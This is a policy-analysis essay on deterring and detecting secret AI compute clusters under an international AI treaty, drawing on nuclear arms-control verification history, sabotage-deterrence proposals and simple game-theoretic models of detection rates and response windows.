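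A penalty will follow only if the injured state finds the evidence convincing, is willing and able to act on it, and can persuade others with it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many of its own allies. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. Evidence of a hidden cluster may be especially easy to dispute. A photograph of a warehouse with a large power supply shows little about the programs running inside, and an intelligence agency with better proof may refuse to publish it for fear of exposing its source.

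Iklé also doubted that governments would have the will to act. He argued that the world's public soon forgets a violation, and that the injured government may not want to endanger other policies, such as a trade deal or a negotiation, over something it can no longer undo. The violator can exploit this hesitation. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization, examines four historical violations to answer Iklé's question at length. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime.

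Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as a product of several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. Under a treaty, monitors must find the cluster, the evidence must convince, the injured government must decide to act, and its action must work. If each step has a 90% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the penalty follows only 66% of the time, which is below the 83% threshold for a prize of 10. Even perfect detection would not be enough if the injured government responded to fewer than 83% of the clusters it found.

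Severity can make this worse, as with Becker's juries. Suppose a treaty threatens a cheater with a payoff of −20, but everyone thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the others will carry out the threat, and that otherwise they will restart their own programs. A detected cheater's average payoff is then −1.1, and the threshold is 68% instead of the 25% the treaty's drafters intended. A threat of −5 with a 90% chance of being carried out lowers the threshold to 52%.

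### Penalties against a nuclear-armed state

The most natural response to a hidden cluster is to resume the research that the treaty had stopped. Iklé called this response "restorative", because it returns the parties to where they would have been without an agreement, and thought that it deterred poorly. A cheater could reason, he wrote, "heads you lose, tails we're even." This is too pessimistic for the running example, where the race is worth 1.0 and compliance 2.5, so the government would be worse off if the treaty collapsed. But for a government that thinks the race is as good as the treaty, C equals R and the threshold is 100%, whatever the size of the prize. Restarting research therefore deters the governments that most want the agreement, but does little to deter one that signed it as a cover.

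The threat to restart is at least fairly credible, because a country can carry it out without allies and without attacking anyone. But a government that is terrified of the race may hesitate, and the threat means little once the cheater is too far ahead to catch. How quickly a country could restart depends on the treaty. Under Plan A the chips keep running in licensed data centers, so a country could redirect them within a short time. If a treaty had shut down most chips or dismantled chip factories, its members would take much longer to restart.

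Iklé preferred responses that go beyond restoration. He wanted the injured country to be visibly ready to spend more on defense and accept a sharper military competition, so that a cheater would fear ending up worse off than if it had never signed. The closest equivalent for AI would be to restart with a much larger program than before. Only the country with more chips or money than its rival could make that threat. A larger program would also increase the danger to both countries, which is a serious drawback for a punishment.

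Economic sanctions can be large, but they work slowly. Iklé expected them to have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and doubted that states could keep them up unless military measures backed them. The United States and China would each hurt themselves by cutting trade with the other, so the target has reason to expect an early compromise. Other countries may not help much. Roberts observes that states seldom join in punishing a violation that does not threaten them, and cites Middle Eastern governments that took little interest in North Korea's nuclear program. A coalition might be easier to form against a hidden cluster large enough to produce a decisive advantage, because it would threaten everyone, but other countries might see a small cluster as a dispute between two great powers.

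Cutting off the supply of new chips is a more focused sanction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is fragile enough for powerful states to block it for months or years. This would come too late to affect the hidden cluster, whose owner already has the chips. It would instead hurt the violator's open data centers and economy, and the loss would grow each year as everyone else's hardware improved. The penalty is therefore serious for a government that expects a long contest but trivial for one that expects to win within months. How easily deliveries can be suspended also depends on who controls the supply. It would take little effort under an arrangement like Plan A, in which both countries manage new chips jointly. Losing a benefit on discovery lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence by as much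 as a fine of the same size, though a secret cheater still collects the benefit until it is discovered.

Unlike all of these, sabotage can stop the project itself. Cyberattacks could damage a data center's equipment or corrupt its work, and agents on the ground could interfere with its power. Sabotage can be fast if an intelligence agency has prepared its access in advance. It can also be secret, so the attacker does not need to persuade the public or its allies, and the victim can keep quiet instead of retaliating. But the attacker has to know where the cluster is and find a way in, and a government that hides a cluster will probably also disconnect it from outside networks.

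A missile strike requires knowing only the cluster's location. It would be quick and could destroy years of work, but it would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Roberts notes that Iklé was writing when the prospect of mutual destruction already ruled out punitive military action between the superpowers. The same prospect rules out a strike on AI chips unless the attacker believes that leaving them alone would be even more dangerous. That belief becomes more plausible as the cluster comes closer to success, so the threat is least credible early on, when a strike would be most useful and the evidence is weakest.

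### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, makes a well-known proposal to deter states from building superintelligence through the threat of sabotage. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger everyone. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have good reason to disable such a project before it succeeds, and knowing this may keep a state from starting one.

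Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project first, when it sees the project as an imminent threat, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is why the system can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses, say which activities would trigger them, and avoid hardening their data centers in ways that look like preparation for a race. The clearest trigger is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. A basic version of MAIM needs no treaty, but they expect more stable versions to include verification.

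In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that gives up its program to avoid sabotage loses the same thing as a state whose program is sabotaged. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, makes a similar point about a rival determined to race. The running example supports them. If sabotage ends the project and both sides then return to the treaty, the cheater loses only the 0.8 it spent, and R is 1.7. For a prize of 10, the threshold is then 90%, higher than the 83% needed when the response is to restart the race. The cheater could also try again. If each attempt has a 90% chance of failing and nothing worse happens, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 41%.

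Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps racing. The state has to spend money protecting its project, it may choose less risky methods, and by ignoring repeated warnings it shows its rivals what it intends, which would justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a project, but deterrence then depends on the stronger measures, which have the weaknesses already described when used against a nuclear power. Sabotage does give the other parties more assurance than a fine or an embargo, meaning more confidence that a violation would fail, because it may end a successful project that a penalty would leave running.

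Other critics doubt that states would see enough or react in time. Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose earlier triggers if it proves faster. Jason Ross Arnold worries that states cannot observe each other's projects well and that sudden advances would surprise them. *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contends that the strategy never reaches an equilibrium and that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to such complaints that any race to superintelligence would have the same dangers, with or without their proposal. That is a fair reply when the alternative is an open race, but it is less persuasive when the alternative is a treaty, because the two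 governments would have agreed not to race and a mistaken strike on a warehouse could end a peace between them.

The threat of sabotage cannot replace detection, because a state must find a cluster before it can sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only if states have a clear view of each other's projects and a good chance of disrupting them. According to the agenda, both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise describe frontier data centers as too large and hot to put underground easily. A hidden cluster, however, can be far smaller, and its owner chooses the site to avoid notice.

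Heavy penalties might even make detection harder. Under a treaty, governments would tell their rivals where their chips are, and a rival that reserves the right to sabotage data centers could use the declaration as a list of targets. Some governments would therefore want to keep a reserve of chips at undeclared sites. States may also get better at defending what they hide. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if AI projects become highly resistant to cyberattacks and other covert interference, only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

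### When the violator can no longer be punished

All of these penalties assume that the injured state can still impose them. A thief who steals a fortune remains subject to the law, but a government that gains a decisive advantage may not be subject to anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations with a simple model. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the attempt. A strike breaks even when the prize V satisfies

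π × V − (1 − π) × D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

This is the same break-even calculation as for a treaty, with retaliation in place of detection. Suppose the strike costs I = 1 and retaliation would do D = 100 in damage. If the strike has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be worth 910 to justify it. At a 90% chance, the prize must be worth about 12, and if success is certain, it only has to cover the cost of 1, however large D is. In the paper's model of an AI race, the first country to build artificial general intelligence that serves its own aims dominates the other in every domain, so the loser has no credible second strike.

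Whether that would happen is uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how an advanced AI might bring it about by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defense that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures to these methods, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. New weapons also have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. If the skeptics are right, a successful cheater gains less than the higher values of T imply and its rivals keep some power to punish it, so deterrence becomes easier. But a government that believes AI would provide these capabilities may still be tempted to cheat.

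A cheater that monitors have already found may also hope to escape punishment. If it faces −20 whether it stops or not, it has a strong reason to hurry, because it can escape punishment only by finishing first. A treaty can reduce this danger by punishing a government much less if it shuts its cluster down and admits inspectors than if it carries on. But the milder terms raise R for any government that plans to surrender if discovered, which weakens the original threat.

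Penalties also work only if monitors find a hidden cluster in time to respond. Suppose they will eventually find 95% of clusters but only 40% in time, and that the worst available penalty is as bad as a catastrophe. A government seeking a prize of 3.2 would comply, because an 18% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. For a prize of 10, the chance would have to be 69%, so the government would cheat even though it was nearly certain of being discovered eventually.

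## What earlier treaties required monitors to detect, and what they missed

Nuclear inspectors have long worked to targets that combine a detection probability with a deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons do not use their reactors and fuel plants to make them. Its published targets are probably the closest thing in arms control to a standard for how much detection is enough.

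### The inspectors' targets

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing.

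The IAEA's deadlines for detecting a loss of nuclear material depend on how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days if the country starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months if the plutonium or highly enriched uranium is still in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it starts with low-enriched uranium. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA aimed to detect losses of these materials within one month, three months and one year respectively. A country with metal could therefore finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

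The target detection probability determines how many items inspectors check. The usual levels are 90%, 50% and 20%. If a store holds N items and a country would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity, inspectors check a sample of

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up, where β is the chance they accept of missing the loss. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 0.8 kilograms of plutonium in each. A country would have to empty ten cans, so inspectors must check 21 for a 90% chance of finding one of them, 7 for a 50% chance and 3 for a 20% chance. If each can held 4 kilograms, two would be enough for a bomb, and a 90% chance would require checking 69. These figures assume that an inspector who checks an emptied can always notices.

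The IAEA also limits false alarms so that inspectors have fewer discrepancies to investigate. Measurements at a plant that processes uranium or plutonium in bulk never add up exactly, so small apparent losses are normal. The 2001 edition put the chance that a statistical test indicates a loss when nothing is missing at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as a typical value.

None of these percentages applies to a secret plant, because the formula requires N and inspectors have no list of what is in a building they don't know about. The IAEA does try to detect undeclared material and activities, but the glossary gives no standard probability for doing so, and it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". A 90% chance of finding a hidden cluster would therefore be a much more ambitious target than the IAEA's 90%, which applies to checking cans in a known room.

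### Violations that matter, found in time

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard doesn't specify a percentage. A treaty can meet it even if small violations, and some large ones with little military value, go undetected. For example, the Soviet Union's giant radar near Krasnoyarsk clearly violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, but it would have been of little help in shooting down American missiles.

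How much a treaty's monitors must detect depends on how well the injured country could cope with a violation. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. In Senate testimony titled *The New START Treaty*, the State Department asked whether the United States could detect significant cheating well before it threatened national security. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, argued in a letter described by Fox News (2015) that Russia could not gain a military advantage by cheating, because the United States could put its submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads.

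In the break-even formula, Gates was arguing that T, the value of undetected cheating, would be barely higher than the value of complying. If T were 2.6 instead of 3.2 in the running example, the threshold would drop from 32% to 6%. This helps explain why the United States could accept some doubt about Russian compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, after inspections had stopped. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. A treaty on AI could use the American standard, but the standard would be much harder to meet if a successful cheater could gain a decisive advantage, because no reserve of submarines would then make up for a missed violation.

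### Twenty inspections or three

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests and failed, largely because they could not agree on how much uncertainty to accept. Instruments could detect underground explosions from far away but often could not distinguish small ones from earthquakes. American officials thought only a visit to the site could settle the doubtful cases.

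*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through declassified American documents. In 1958, experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. Months later, American data seemed to show that far more Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions than the experts had assumed. The new estimate was wrong, but the work behind it was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

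The number of inspections that American officials thought necessary varied widely. In June 1959 they discussed 100 a year. In July, President Eisenhower's science adviser said that inspectors would have a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons unless they inspected about 1,715 events a year. In May 1960 officials settled on inspecting 20% of the unidentified events above a certain size, which came to about 20 visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered three.

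If 20 visits a year would cover 20% of suspicious events, there must be about 100 such events a year. If inspectors picked events at random and always recognized an explosion, 20 visits would give them a 20% chance of catching a single test and a 67% chance of catching at least one of five. With three visits, the chances would be 3% and 14%. Intelligence about where to look would improve the chances in both cases.

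The United States then lowered its demand to 12 visits in 1961 and to between eight and ten in 1962. New research justified part of the reduction, because it found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions. If the number of suspicious events dropped from 100 to 50, ten visits would cover the same 20% of them that 20 visits had covered before. But the bargaining continued after that, and TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* lists a US request for seven visits in February 1963. President Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiator to accept five.

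The Soviet figure had even less to do with seismology. In December 1962, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two to four inspections, the number he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered. Dean insisted that he had offered eight to ten, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov rejected the scientific case for the number of inspections and repeated the offer of two or three, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Khrushchev considered inspectors spies and admitted in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

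By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were only two or three inspection visits a year apart. With 50 suspicious events a year, raising the number of visits from three to five would have raised the chance of catching at least one of five secret tests from 27% to 41%. Eisenhower had wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", but conservative senators demanded an ironclad system. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, compared the risks that matter to a government deciding whether to sign, and thought undetected cheating was a smaller risk than having no treaty.

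In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory, and left underground tests legal. A treaty on AI could avoid a similar impasse by permitting clusters too small for monitors to find, but this would help only if such clusters were not dangerous.

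Governments can also demand more certainty as a way to refuse a deal. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* reports that President Nixon told negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently targeted warheads, although he must have known that the Soviets were very unlikely to accept inspection. A government that demands a 99% chance of finding hidden clusters may likewise not want a treaty.

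### Six secret projects and how they came to light

The table lists the best-known cases in which a country hid work that a treaty banned or required it to declare. The starting dates are approximate. The time hidden is measured until the work became public or inspectors found signs of it, though intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier.

| Project | Time hidden | What exposed it | What followed |
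|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About 10 years, to 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector, satellite images and inspectors | Inspectors dismantled the program, and the IAEA gained wider powers |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | 14 years, 1975 to 1989 | A defector, ten years after a suspicious anthrax outbreak | Admission in 1992, then visits that soon lapsed |
| North Korea, plutonium | About 3 years, to 1992 | Inspectors' samples, then satellite images | A freeze in 1994, withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, a nuclear test in 2006 |
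| Syria, reactor | About 6 years, to 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | About 2 years, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, bombing in 2025 |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | About 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | More sanctions, the same deal, bombing in 2025 |

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. IAEA inspectors kept visiting its declared nuclear center at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong, because their job was to account for declared material. Some of the secret work went on in other buildings at the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. A defector described the program, and inspectors caught trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

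This failure led the IAEA to try, from 1993, to check that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct, and to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it. The United States later made the opposite mistake about Iraq. It invaded in 2003, convinced that Iraq had revived its weapons programs, and found that Iraq had not.

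The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any provision for inspections. The Soviet Union had joined it but expanded its biological weapons program under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and agreed to let American and British experts visit, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

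**North Korea.** This was the only one of the six projects that routine inspections uncovered. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed after American officials accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. Monitors had caught the cheating 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test but did not prevent the test, which supports Iklé's warning that detection alone does not deter. In 2010 North Korea surprised visiting American scientists by showing them a finished enrichment plant.

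**Syria.** With North Korean help, Syria built a reactor in a remote valley near the Euphrates and disguised the building. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside it, and Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but inspectors who came in 2008 still found particles of uranium. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, but the Security Council took no action.

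**Iran.** In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. Inspectors then learned that Iran had been working on enrichment in secret for 18 years, so the two years in the table count only the plant. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain, in September 2009. American, British and French intelligence agencies were already watching Fordow, and their governments made it public a few days later. Sanctions and negotiations led to a 2015 deal that limited enrichment and widened inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits.

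By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains enough uranium-235 for ten significant quantities. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States bombed and damaged known nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran then restricted inspections, and in September the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal returned. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks.

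### What the record leaves out

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. It found no known major failures in the strongest systems in wide use, including safeguards under the Additional Protocol and inspections under the later US-Russian missile treaties. Those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and detected them all.

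This is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases. If there were three attempts and monitors detected all of them, the detection probability could still be far below 100%. Even at 37%, monitors would detect all three about 5% of the time. Known failures also exclude any violation that nobody has discovered.

Some hidden weapons come to light only because their owner reveals them. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reports that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had an extensive inspection system and required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. The United States did not learn that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had SS-23s until 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying some of its own. Those countries were not parties to the treaty, so it was debatable whether the missiles were a Soviet violation, but American monitors had missed them.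 South Africa built six nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and disclosed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. Other governments had suspected a program but could not be sure how far it had gone.

The times in the table have the same weakness, because they include only exposed projects. A project that has stayed hidden for 30 years would raise the average considerably if it could be counted.

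Successful deterrence is missing from the record too, because a government that considers a secret program and drops it for fear of discovery usually leaves no evidence. Decades without a violation could mean that monitoring deterred everyone or that nobody wanted to cheat. The record therefore cannot provide a break-even detection probability. It does show that governments will cheat on treaties they have signed and can hide a large project for several years.

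### Whether hiding is getting easier

Allison and Herzog (2025) ask in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* whether new technology will help countries hide nuclear weapons programs more than it helps others find them. Their score for hiding starts at 20 and grows smoothly toward a ceiling of 120, as companies improve AI, design software and 3D printing for commercial reasons. Their score for detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have usually improved monitoring only after a crisis.

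In their formula, the gap between the scores determines the probability of detection. Detection is almost certain at the starting gap of 30 points, but the probability drops to 55% when the scores are equal and to about 10% when the hiding score is much higher. They assume a 5% chance each year that some country starts a secret weapons program. In some versions, this chance rises by as much as fourfold as hiding becomes easier. The table gives their estimates of the chance that at least one program goes undetected over ten years.

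| Hiding technology doubles every | Usual progress in detection | Large early investment in detection | Usual progress, more countries tempted | Large investment, more countries tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment works very well when concealment technology improves slowly, but hardly at all when it improves fast. Under the model's formulas, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months in the fastest case. The large investment delays this by only four months, and detection never catches up. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case, governments should rely more on restricting the technologies themselves and on reducing countries' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

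The model is meant as a way to structure the problem, and several of its inputs are weak. The scores have no units. The detection formula uses the IAEA's 90% figure, which applies to declared material, as a guide to finding undeclared enrichment. The evidence given for the rate of new programs is the four found since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, or two if programs that began earlier do not count. Undiscovered programs would push the rate higher. The seven-month doubling time comes from the growth of AI abilities, which may not make a centrifuge plant easier to hide at anything like the same speed.

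A more persuasive argument is that commercial technology improves steadily while governments upgrade theirs only occasionally, and this probably applies to hidden clusters too. Chip designers make their products more efficient every year, so a cluster with a given amount of computing power needs less space and electricity, but monitors may improve their methods only after they have missed something.

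### From uranium to chips

Baker compares nuclear and AI treaties and is cautiously optimistic that AI treaties can be verified. Both kinds of treaty have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect secrets from inspectors and keep track of items with civilian uses across a whole country. Governments have accepted a lot of this before. Nearly all of them tell the IAEA where their nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting large data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Baker concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and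 setting up an early, incomplete monitoring system that governments could quickly extend.

Informants, exiles or spies helped to expose most of the projects in the table. A large secret data center would also need builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. The IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

The comparison with nuclear treaties is weakest on physical evidence. Uranium and plutonium leave particles that inspectors can identify long afterwards, which is how they found traces in Syria after the government had cleared the site. Chips emit no radiation, and once the owner has moved them out, the building may look like any other former data center or warehouse. Chips also have many ordinary uses, whereas few businesses have a reason to buy centrifuges. The Soviet biological weapons program may be a better guide on both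 points, because its laboratories and fermenters could also have made vaccines. Even a deadly leak did not establish what the Soviet Union was doing, and proof came only from a defector.

An AI treaty would also lack a stable equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA's glossary gives 8 kilograms for plutonium in both its 2001 and 2022 editions. But if better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. Monitors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters to maintain the same protection.

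Nuclear monitors also had time to learn from their mistakes. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear systems replaced weaker ones, and the IAEA's most important reforms followed its failure in Iraq. That failure was survivable because Iraq had still not built a bomb after about ten years of secret work. By contrast, a government that hides finished chips can use them as soon as it has power and cooling. If a hidden cluster could bring a decisive advantage in two years, detection at the pace shown in the table would be far too slow, since only Natanz was discovered within two years.

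## Detection in time to respond

Inspectors can aim for either early or timely detection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces both aims to the text behind nuclear safeguards agreements, which calls for "timely" detection and for deterrence through the risk of "early" detection. If the aim is early detection, the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the length of the violation, so 100 days is twice as bad as 50. If the aim is timely detection, the inspector wins only by finding the violation within a critical time. For nuclear material, that time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a country needs to make weapon parts. For customs officers guarding a strait, it is a single night, because smugglers will have crossed by morning.

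The owner of a hidden cluster can copy a finished model in minutes and move the copies anywhere, so destroying the cluster afterwards achieves little. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a banned training run after the model has been trained and copied provides information, not a warning. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) was the first study to examine what deters a violator when inspectors must detect the violation within a critical time. Its test is the usual break-even condition, except that a finding counts as a success for the inspector only if it comes within that time.

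### The detection rate and the response window

The critical time for a hidden cluster is the response window, the period in which a finding still lets the other side prevent or cancel the violator's gain. Let w be its length in months, and let m be the detection rate, the expected number of findings per month while the violation continues. Suppose the rate never changes. If the window is divided into n short intervals, the chance of a finding in each is about m × w / n, and the chance of no finding in any of them is

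(1 − m × w / n)ⁿ.

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−m × w). The chance of catching the violator in time is therefore

1 − exp(−m × w).

Monitors with a detection rate of 0.05 a month make one finding every 20 months on average. They have a 26% chance of finding a cluster within six months, 45% within a year, 70% within two years and 95% within five years. Doubling the time available raises the chance as much as doubling the rate, because the chance depends only on the rate multiplied by the time.

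The rate is unlikely to be constant. Construction crews and equipment deliveries may make a cluster easiest to find before it begins research. That would help monitors, because they could search during construction as well as during the response window. If construction and research each take a year, the same monitors have a 70% chance of finding the cluster in time instead of 45%. But a cheater who moves chips into an existing building can avoid most of this exposure.

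### A follower six months behind

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives a response window from a model of two countries, a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0 (an AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). At full speed the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Computing capacity doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so the speed of research doubles every year.

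The follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and by picking up algorithms the leader has already developed, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy, and stops when the follower catches up. A follower that is six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing.

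A simplified version with constant research speed makes this easier to follow. Suppose the follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. The leader then halts. When the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies only 0.4 units a month, so its speed has dropped to 0.6. Near the end it moves at little more than 0.2. If δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research, the time to catch up is

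ln(1 + u) / δ.

With δ at about 13% and u at about 3.9, this comes to 12 months, twice the original lead. In Gan's full version, research also speeds up as AI improves. Diffusion in that version closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, which put the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit these figures, so the implied importance of diffusion is sensitive to them. With a 12-month catch-up time, the simplified model attributes 94% of the follower's progress to diffusion if the lead is four months, but only 58% if the lead is eight.

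If the leader is pausing under a treaty and the follower secretly breaks it, the leader has to detect the violation and restart its own program before the follower catches up. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the leader has 12 months to detect the violation if it can restart immediately, or ten months if restarting takes two.

### Whether the other side would restart

Each government has four possible payoffs, which earlier calculations have used separately.

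| | Rival pauses | Rival breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Government pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Government breaks out | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In Gan's game, both governments prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by breaking out, whatever the other does. The leader therefore proposes a detection rate, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each government pays its share of the monitoring in advance, then chooses whether to pause or secretly break out. If only one breaks out and monitors detect it within the window, the other can restart its program or keep waiting.

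Gan gives an exact condition for when the injured government would really restart. Let Z be the value of complete strategic control, χ the government's share of control in a race, and Y the value of survival apart from control. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe when one country advances and p₂ the chance when both do, and let c and d be the costs of developing AI and of pausing. Restarting is the better choice if

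(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y.

The left side is the control that the government regains, multiplied by its chance of survival. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to survival. In the example, control is worth 4 to the government and survival is worth 1. If it restarts, it regains half of that control with a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, for a gain of 1.2. It also spends an extra 0.6 and raises the risk to its survival by 20 percentage points, for a loss of 0.8. The government would restart because the gain exceeds the loss.

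This result depends on how much governments value control. If complete control were worth 2.5 instead of 4, a successful breakout would still have a higher payoff than complying (2.0 compared with about 1.8). But a government that discovered the breakout would wait rather than race, because its payoff would be 0.6 from waiting and 0.55 from racing. Monitoring would then not deter breakouts, however quickly it detected them.

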